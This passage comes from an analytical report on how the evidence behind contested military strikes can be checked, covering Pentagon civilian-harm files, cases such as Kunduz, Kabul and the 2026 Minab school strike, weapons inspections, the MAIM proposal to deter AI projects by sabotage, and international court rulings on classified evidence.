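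A drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days, and the investigators acknowledged that "no overtly nefarious activity was observed." The analysts had nevertheless treated everything they saw as confirmation. They thought that men opening a gate were acting as men would at an ISIS headquarters. They saw no weapons and no women outdoors, but reasoned that ISIS did not display its weapons openly and that women in ISIS-held Mosul rarely left the house. The investigators concluded that nobody had been careless, but readers can dispute that conclusion because the same pages record both what the analysts saw and how they interpreted it. The caption gave a different reason for the attack, so nobody could have assessed the analysts' reasoning from it.

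Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian deaths in airstrikes, reported in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the coalition did not reply publicly in the three weeks after Khan and Gopal's article appeared.

### The Pentagon's own files

Through further requests and lawsuits, The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 internal military assessments of reported civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analyzed them together, which military officials admitted they had not done. The military had classed 216 of the reports as credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Times reporters visited the sites of 60 of those cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found both the exact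 point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

The table compares the causes of harm listed in the files with those found at the sites. The harm from a single strike could have several causes, and "casualties" includes the injured.

| Cause | Military's files | Sites visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents; nearly a third of casualties |
| Failing to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases; nearly three-quarters of casualties |
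| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| People entering the area after the weapon was fired | More than half of credible cases; 10% of casualties | No figure given |

Military reviewers visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. They mostly rewatched the attacker's video, which can show a man who walks into the frame after launch but not a family indoors. The files therefore probably recorded accidents well and mistaken identity badly, although mistaken identity is the error that matters most in deciding whether a building was a lawful target. Two researchers had warned in a 2018 military study that such reviews would probably undercount cases of mistaken identity.

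Some of the difference between the columns may reflect which strikes were included, since the reporters did not choose their sites at random and more than half of the assessments were still secret. Comparisons of the military's account with ground evidence from the same strike are more reliable. In January 2017 the coalition bombed what it believed was a headquarters for foreign ISIS fighters in Mosul. Reviewers rejected a report of civilian deaths after watching 82 seconds of footage. Reporters established that the strike had killed 16 people in three civilian homes, and that ISIS buildings down the street were untouched. The Pentagon accepted this in September 2020. Where a credible allegation originally came from a ground investigation by journalists or nongovernmental groups, the military's death toll was close to theirs. In the other cases, the reporters found nearly twice as many deaths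 as the military had acknowledged.

The files also contained facts that investigators could not have learned by visiting the ruins or interviewing survivors. Before strikes in the Syrian city of Tabqa in March 2017, officials had taken one building off a restricted list because they judged that only ISIS was using it. The intelligence package included a warning that the evidence for this was "insufficient." The case for striking that building and a second supposed headquarters rested on single reports that were months old, and analysts had less than two minutes of video of each. The strikes on these and two other targets killed at least ten civilians.

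Planners of a June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, had calculated that no civilians would die. The factory's explosives went off and killed as many as 70 civilians, many of them from displaced families squatting nearby. The planners' prediction, which was recorded in the file, matters more to proportionality than the death toll does.

In another case the attackers changed their justification after the strike. In November 2016 a special operations task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory near Raqqa. Military reviewers found that it was more likely a cotton gin. The task force still called it a legitimate target, but now because ISIS reportedly controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton production. This justification relied on the disputed "war-sustaining" argument, and the task force had not used it to obtain approval for the strike.

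A Central Command spokesman told Khan that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself cause for discipline. That is consistent with the reasonable-commander standard, but someone still has to check whether the information was the best available. In many of these cases, the unit that carried out the strike also investigated it.

### NATO's bombing of Serbian television

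Prosecutors, unlike journalists, can demand answers, though they may not receive them. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set up a committee to consider whether the bombing warranted a criminal investigation. The committee advised against one in its final report of June 2000. It worked mainly from public documents, including field research by Human Rights Watch, and assumed that NATO's press statements were generally reliable. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about particular incidents, NATO replied in general terms. The committee did not speak to anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing.

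The limits of that material affected the committee's assessment of NATO's bombing of the Serbian state television building in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, which killed an estimated 10 to 17 people. NATO said the broadcasting system was also part of the military's communications network, and it criticized the station's propaganda. The committee doubted that propaganda alone could justify the attack but thought disrupting military communications could. It accepted that disrupting those communications had been NATO's main aim.

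Russia's Ministry of Defense made much the same claim about De Novo in 2026. The committee could say that the attack was acceptable if NATO's description was right, but it could not test that description without NATO's target file. It recommended no further action partly because it thought an investigation was unlikely to obtain enough evidence, which is different from finding that the evidence showed the attacks were lawful.

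### The hospital in Kunduz

The US inquiry into the bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, had far better access. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a trauma center run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. (This was separate from the 2009 bombing of fuel tankers near Kunduz, which led to court cases in Germany.) US officials first said a strike on people threatening US forces might have damaged a nearby medical facility. Within days, the American commander said US forces had hit the hospital by mistake.

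Military investigators went to the site, interviewed those involved and had access to the aircraft's recordings and communications. Central Command published a redacted version of their report in April 2016. The crew had meant to attack a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, a few hundred meters from the hospital. The coordinates they entered led to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and picked the hospital. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and it was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without that list loaded.

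With this material, the investigators could establish what the attackers had meant to hit and what they could have known. They concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Central Command disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry. This would have needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and it never took place. Outsiders could read the military's reasons in unusual detail but had to trust its choice of what to redact.

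### The drone strike in Kabul

Reporters investigating the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 had no file to work from at first. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous." Officials said a large secondary explosion proved that the car hit in the strike had been carrying explosives.

These claims concerned physical things in a city that reporters could reach. The New York Times obtained security-camera footage from the office of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, showing him and his colleagues loading containers of water. His colleagues accounted for his movements that day, and weapons experts who examined images of the courtyard saw no sign of a second large blast. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake.

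The reporters showed that the target was civilian, but they could not show whether the error was reasonable. The Air Force's inspector general could consider that question because he had the drone video and could interview the people involved. He identified errors but found no violation of the law. His full report stayed classified, so outsiders again could not see most of the evidence for the conclusion.

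If officials had said only that secret intelligence linked Ahmadi to ISIS, the footage of the water containers would have been much weaker evidence against their claim. Public statements about data centers, like that hypothetical one, have given visitors to the ruins little to check.

### The al-Jalaa tower

On 15 May 2021 Israel destroyed the al-Jalaa tower in Gaza, which contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The Israeli military telephoned a warning about an hour beforehand, and nobody died. The military said Hamas's military intelligence was using the building. In June Israel's ambassador to the United Nations told the Associated Press that Hamas had been developing a system there to jam Israel's missile defenses.

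Al-Jalaa is the most like a strike on a shared data center of these cases, because the alleged military user was said to be one of several tenants and to do electronic work. Israel published no evidence for either claim. The Associated Press said it had worked in the building for about 15 years and had seen no sign of Hamas. Human Rights Watch later interviewed people who had lived or worked in this and other destroyed towers and found no evidence of a military presence when Israel attacked. Their testimony counts against the claim, but a neighbor might not recognize a small team working on electronics behind a closed door.

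The US secretary of state first said that he had not seen any evidence. He later said that the United States had received information through intelligence channels, but he would not discuss it, so the public could not assess what an ally had learned. Clearing the building had saved lives, but demolition had destroyed most of what an inspector might have examined. The warning is also not evidence of how the building was used, because the law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions however strong its case for the target.

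### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll between 168 and 180. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said nobody outside the government had confirmed the figures.

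Outsiders could establish a good deal about the building. Archived copies of the school's website showed that it stood next to a Revolutionary Guards compound. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and play markings on the ground in 2018. The attacker was harder to identify. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali of Reuters, cites a munitions consultant who said that air-delivered weapons had probably hit both the school and the compound, but that investigators would normally need weapon remnants to determine responsibility. Unnamed officials also told the journalists that American forces were attacking targets in the south while Israel struck missile sites in the west, and that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

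Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the result. Its progress is unclear. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had failed for months to launch the final phase, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* described the delayed part as an intelligence review. But in September officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. By mid-October Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. A House bill would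 require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon says that the investigation is continuing.

The only published findings by an official inquiry appear to be those of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. In September 2026 it said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court needs to convict. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence." The satellite images are strong evidence of the failure to verify, because the United States could have seen for years that the site had changed. Whether the failure went beyond negligence depends more on what particular people knew or ignored, which a target file may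 show.

The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation spoke anonymously. They told the Los Angeles Times that the military had listed the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guards facility and never corrected the entry. Some analysts had noticed the changes, and one reportedly logged them in 2019 in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also blamed the rush to prepare the first day's targets and cuts that reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though it is not clear that a review would have caught the error.

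Reports about the role of AI decision support rely on the same kind of source. According to these officials, the outdated entry went into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes. The officials could not explain why some personnel expected the software to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company later added a function to check for such inconsistencies.

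No published document appears to confirm that Maven contributed to the error. According to the officials, people had mistaken the school for a base years earlier, and their successors relied on software to catch the mistake. Later articles repeat the claim that "over-reliance" on AI contributed to the attack. The Straits Times attributes this claim to Bloomberg's investigation, which also produced the account in the Los Angeles Times, so the two newspapers do not independently confirm it. If Maven kept records of who opened the site's entry and what the software displayed, those records could show much more about its role.

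### Why these cases give no general error rate

People investigate strikes that seem to have gone wrong, so the cases in Belgrade, Kunduz, Kabul, Gaza and Minab can't show how often attackers choose the wrong target, and collecting more such cases wouldn't change that. The Pentagon's files have the same limitation, because each began with a report of civilian harm. Of those 1,311 reports, 216 were credible, but nobody can calculate from these figures what share of all strikes harmed civilians.

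Khan and Gopal avoided this problem within their three areas by visiting every site, including those where nobody had died. But their rate counts strikes that killed civilians, which can include attacks on real military objectives. If one strike in five killed civilians, and about half of those had no visible ISIS target nearby, then roughly one strike in ten killed civilians with no visible ISIS target nearby. The sample gives no rate for strikes that hit the wrong building and killed nobody. That rate would matter for data centers, because an attacker could destroy a wholly civilian site at night without killing anyone.

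The amount of public evidence also depends on the country. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on American, British and German targeting, Marchant (2019) found that Britain was the most secretive of the three about military and intelligence operations. The United States releases redacted reports and has a freedom of information law that reporters can use in court. This is partly why more is known about American mistakes, and it does not show that other armed forces make fewer.

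Some findings do not depend on how often strikes go wrong. The Razzo case shows that the public reason for an attack can differ from the one in the file. Khan's records show that a review limited to the attacker's own video can miss people a visitor to the site would soon hear about. These are reasons to ask for the file and send someone to the site, but they don't make it probable that Russia's claim about a particular data center, or Ukraine's unstated case against Yandex, was false.

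Site visits would also be less informative after a strike on a data center. Khan and Gopal could ask neighbors whether ISIS had used a house. At a data center, an investigator would have to ask the provider and its customers instead, and find a way to check their answers.

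## Inspections of suspected weapons sites

Arms inspectors routinely visit factories and laboratories that a government calls civilian, question the staff, and compare the answers with records, equipment and samples. In five cases since 1998, states justified using force partly by saying that such sites served a weapons program. In each case, inspectors or hired scientists examined sites before the attack, after it, or both.

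### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, killing one person. Al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania two weeks earlier. US officials said the factory was producing EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the only physical evidence the officials described was a soil sample supposedly collected two months before the attack, which a laboratory had analyzed a month later.

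CBS News reported that the sample came from "the vicinity" of the plant and that, according to officials, EMPTA's only known use was to make nerve gas, though it also has uses in making pesticides and medicines. An expert told the network, "Soil samples don't lie." But even if the laboratory analyzed the soil correctly, the public had to trust the officials about where it came from and who had handled it.

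The factory's owner, who later sued the United States, hired Thomas Tullius, the head of Boston University's chemistry department, to oversee a second study. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, the samples came from 13 places at the site, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product in the samples.

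This is better evidence about the factory than one sample from an undisclosed spot, because regular production should have left residue in the tank. It is not conclusive, because the owner paid for the study and a few sealed drums passing through the site might have left no trace. Thousands of medicine bottles in the ruins proved that the plant made medicine, but it could also have made something else.

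The dispute might have ended if both sides had tested parts of the original sample, but the United States did not release it. It also opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. Sudan then sent the UN a study by Michael Barletta of the Monterey Institute, which the UN circulated with the *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. Barletta thought the factory had probably not been involved in chemical weapons work, though he could not rule out that a small amount of the chemical had once been there.

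### Iraq before and after the invasion

Before the US-led invasion of March 2003, the United States and Britain said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away, while the United States was threatening to invade. They could build on the work of earlier inspectors, who had spent most of the 1990s cataloguing and destroying Iraq's weapons.

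By mid-March the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the commission, questioned satellite images that the United States had presented as evidence that Iraq had moved banned munitions out of a depot before an inspection. He said the movements could just as easily have been routine.

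The inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's weapons. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. The inspectors had no way to tell whether these bombs still existed or Iraq had destroyed them without keeping proof. Governments that already distrusted Iraq treated the gap as evidence of hidden weapons.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, could search anywhere, read captured files and question imprisoned scientists. It found only some old shells, and in 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Its work confirmed the inspectors' earlier findings, but required the occupation of the country.

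### A reactor in the Syrian desert

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour in Syria. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. The United States said in April 2008 that the building had been a secret nuclear reactor and released photographs, some of them apparently from inside. Syria said the building was an ordinary military one. By the time of the US statement, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site.

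Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, more than nine months after the attack. They still found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Besides the particles, it relied on the building's dimensions, its connection to a pumping station on the river, and Syria's purchases of equipment.

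A reactor is relatively easy to identify from photographs because it needs shielding, cooling and fuel, and few other buildings need all three in the same arrangement. Old photographs therefore remained useful after the building was gone.

### Barzah, inspected before and after

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning such weapons, inspected the Barzah research center in Damascus twice in 2017. After the second visit, it reported finding no banned or controlled chemicals in its samples and no activity that broke the treaty. The report came out about three weeks before the United States, Britain and France destroyed the center on 14 April 2018 in response to a chemical attack at Douma. The US military described Barzah as a place for developing, producing and testing chemical and biological weapons.

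The inspectors' finding is evidence against production at the site in 2017. It is weaker evidence about research, much of which is done on paper and on computers, and about the months between the last visit and the attack.

Inspectors returned in November 2018, and one of their samples contained a chemical on the treaty's second list, which covers substances with some civilian uses. Syria's explanations did not satisfy the OPCW. The sample makes the clean result of 2017 less reassuring, though it does not prove that the attackers were right in April. That question stayed partly open even though an accepted inspector had visited the site before and after the attack.

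### Iran's bombed nuclear sites

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Inspectors knew more about these sites than about those in any of the other cases. Iran had declared its main enrichment plants, and the IAEA had been measuring the uranium there for years. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% suitable for bombs. Israel said that Iran was close to building a weapon, but inspectors could not tell from the uranium what Iran's leaders had decided. Days after the attacks began, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

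The attacks left inspectors without most of this knowledge. Iran has not let them into any of the seven sites hit in June 2025, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. Iran's government has not accounted for the highly enriched uranium, and the estimate of 440.9 kg is now a year and a half old. Further American and Israeli strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

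According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, before inspectors arrived. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran did readmit inspectors elsewhere. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many facilities that the June attacks had not touched. A year later access was narrower. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Grossi told the agency's board, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls Bushehr the only visit since the June 2025 strikes, which the agency's own statement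 of 2025 contradicts.)

Iran's conditions for inspections have varied. In August 2026 its atomic energy chief wanted an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would have to wait until the war had permanently ended and Iran's demands were met. Four Western governments replied that there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's fear of further attacks is plausible, since the sites have been attacked in two successive years, but refusing access would also suit Iran if it had moved the uranium.

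The IAEA said in its report of 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency was admitting that it did not know whether any material had been diverted, but readers could easily mistake this for an accusation of diversion.

| Case | Claim | Inspection | Result |
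| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khartoum, 1998 | Factory made a nerve-agent ingredient | Owner's chemist sampled 13 places afterwards | No trace found; US sample not released |
| Iraq, 2003 | Hidden chemical and biological weapons; revived nuclear program | UN inspectors before the invasion, US-led team after it | No stockpiles and no revived program |
| Dair Alzour, 2007 | Secret reactor | One IAEA visit nine months later | Very likely a reactor |
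| Barzah, 2018 | Chemical and biological weapons work | OPCW visits before and after | Nothing found in 2017; one unexplained chemical in 2018 |
| Iran, 2025 | Iran was close to a nuclear weapon | Years of IAEA monitoring; no access to bombed sites since | Stockpile estimated as of June 2025, whereabouts now unknown |

### The same methods at an AI facility

A declared baseline helped most in Iran, where inspectors could say how much uranium was unaccounted for. No treaty requires states to declare their AI facilities. If a state declared how many processors a building holds, an inspector could count them, but the count would not narrow down their purpose the way 60% enrichment does for uranium, because few civilian activities need uranium enriched to that level. A declaration of what the processors were running would be more useful, but it might be out of date the same day.

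Physical traces can last for years. A British laboratory found the remains of nerve agent in soil that Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had collected in northern Iraq four years after an attack. Syria could bury a reactor and still leave uranium particles behind. A data center operator can erase a model or send it abroad without leaving anything in the soil. Some files may survive on damaged disks, but if the customer encrypted them, they are unreadable without the key.

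One advantage of disks over soil is that investigators can give each side an exact copy, so neither has to trust the other's laboratory. Investigators would still need a record of who had held the disk since the attack, because anyone with a copy of a military model can put it on a disk.

An inspection nine months after the strike was soon enough at Dair Alzour, but it would be much too late at most data centers. Yandex says it has since moved its supercomputers out of Sasovo, so an inspector who went there now might find empty halls. Even an inspector who arrived the morning after a strike would see only what had been running when the power failed, and the attacker's claim might be about what was running the week before.

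There is also no inspector for AI data centers that both sides have accepted. The IAEA and the OPCW work under treaties that their members joined before any particular dispute, but AI has no comparable body. Without such an inspector in Khartoum, each side chose its own chemist. A data center's owner would also want managed access, so that inspectors could look for an army's workload without reading other customers' files.

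Inspectors could establish whether the building was a data center, roughly how much computing it could do, and whether part of it had separate locks, cables and guards for a military customer. To learn what the machines had computed, they would need the operator's records or some way of measuring the computing itself.

### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The claims discussed so far were that a site already served an armed force or a weapons program. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, consider attacks motivated by what an AI project might produce. They expect a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals. They argue that rivals would sabotage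 such a project before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage could deter states from trying.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable rivals' destabilizing AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers and finally to wider hostilities. States could use the threat to demand inspections. They would also develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacked a data center that only served consumers.

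The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, as Hendrycks accepts. Under the nuclear doctrine a state retaliates after an attack, which is easy to detect, whereas under MAIM it acts first, because of something a rival is doing inside its laboratories. Hendrycks' main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

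### Whether a rival could see the trigger

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a foreign government could not monitor the line at which AI takes over AI research. The takeover is gradual, so no single day marks the crossing. A model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and even developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state would need inspections to monitor the line but would have to threaten an attack over that line to get them.

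In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI development. They might see China stockpiling processors for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or they might miss a better algorithm that needed few processors, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

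False alarms can outnumber true ones even if the analysts are good. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 100 large AI sites is running a recursion, and that analysts would recognize it 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each of the other 99 sites 5% of the time. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.95 false ones, so only about 15% of the sites they suspected would be running the recursion that justified an attack. Further evidence about each suspected site would make the alarms more reliable, but it would have to come from inside the project.

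*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM needs projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more favorable to MAIM, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

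*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without its proposed scheme. It cites projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice. It also argues that deterrence does not need precise lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

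A vague threat can probably make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether a particular building meets the threshold for a strike. If governments would be tempted to attack on poor evidence anyway, that is a reason to want better evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison does not help their case on transparency, because Iran has shut inspectors out of the sites since they were bombed. Iraq is a better precedent for them, since the threat of invasion helped get inspectors back in. But a state under threat may conclude from Iraq that it will be attacked whatever the inspectors find.

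Other proposals would require less of observers. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can see more easily. That would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI for a time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

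### The legal question in peacetime

Ukraine and Russia were already at war when they attacked each other's data centers, so each strike raised the question of whether the building was a military objective. A state that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would first need a right to use force at all. It would have to rely on self-defense unless the UN Security Council authorized the strike or the other state consented. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many states also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that may develop later.

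Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, saying the reactor would eventually produce nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, but under the current UN Charter, building a powerful technology is not an armed attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticizes the scheme, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote its authors as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive."

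The evidence would have to concern a coming attack. In 2017 Britain's attorney general listed factors for judging imminence, including the immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, the harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. For an AI project, a government would need evidence that the system could soon do serious military harm, that the rival had decided to use it that way, and that waiting or negotiating would lose the last chance to stop it. Satellite images of a data center could at most help establish the first point. Establishing the second would require evidence of orders or plans. Hendrycks and Khoja instead argue that no state could trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it, but this shows only that a state couldn't rule out an attack, not that one is coming.

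The evidence for the Khartoum strike had the same gap. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense after the embassy bombings, which were armed attacks that had already happened. But even a perfect soil sample would have shown only what was in the ground near the factory. The United States also needed evidence connecting the factory to al-Qaeda and to further attacks.

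An attacker gets less benefit of the doubt on whether it needed to defend itself than on its choice of target. In a 2003 case over US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice described the requirement that self-defense be necessary as "strict and objective," with no room for discretion. Lawyers still argue about whether a reasonable mistake could ever excuse a state that defended itself against an attack that was not coming.

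A private laboratory with no military customer might still be a civilian object, even if its research is alarming. If it is, a sound claim of self-defense would not make it a lawful target.

A treaty could provide the baseline and the accepted inspector that AI now lacks, because its members could agree in advance to inspections and to penalties for refusing them. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed in *Time* that states agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. However, such an agreement could not give its members the right to bomb a country that had never joined.

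## Courts faced with classified evidence

Judges can order a government to produce its target file, which journalists and weapons inspectors cannot do. They seldom get all of it, because governments cite national security. Some courts have ruled against a government that could not prove its case without revealing classified evidence. Others have checked whether somebody with access to the file investigated properly, and others have declined to judge the strike. The result often depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses if the judges remain unsure.

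### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and dozens of sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain sued Albania, and the International Court of Justice (1949) considered three versions of Britain's accusation.

Britain barely argued its first claim, that Albania had laid the mines itself. Its second claim was that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at the port of Šibenik, and the judges sent two experts there to check. The judges decided that even if the officer was right, his evidence did not show that the ships had laid the mines off Albania, and that an accusation of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

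The third version was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges would not presume that Albania knew merely because it controlled its waters, and they left the burden of proof on Britain. But they recognized that a state injured on another's territory often cannot obtain direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence," provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

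Albania was keeping a close watch on the Corfu Channel in 1946. Its guns had fired toward British cruisers there that May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. The nearest mine was about 500 meters from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours within sight of observation posts. After the mines were discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and opened no inquiry. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of the danger and had given no warning.

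Albania complained that British warships had come to intimidate it and to study its coastal defenses. One commander's report referred to orders known as XCU, and the judges asked to see them. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed. Britain said the orders covered only what to do if the ships were fired on from the coast, and the crews had not fired even after two ships hit mines.

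The refusal therefore did not hurt Britain's case, mainly because the judges had other evidence of how the ships behaved. Evidence of behavior is less useful when the dispute is about what an attacker knew, since a bomb falls the same way whether or not anyone checked the target.

Britain also argued that it had swept the channel in November, against Albania's wishes, to secure the mines as evidence before anybody could remove them. The judges relied on the mines but rejected the argument, because they thought powerful states would abuse a right to seize evidence abroad.

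### Military use of the oil platforms

Of the cases an international court has decided, the one over US attacks on Iranian offshore oil complexes during the Iran-Iraq War is probably the closest to a strike on a dual-use data center. US forces attacked the Reshadat complex in October 1987 and the Salman and Nasr complexes in April 1988. The United States said it was defending itself after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. It also said Iranian forces were using the platforms.

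The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States, which had to show that Iran had attacked it, that the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack, that the American response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. The judges did not need to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the United States would lose the point if its evidence against Iran was insufficient.

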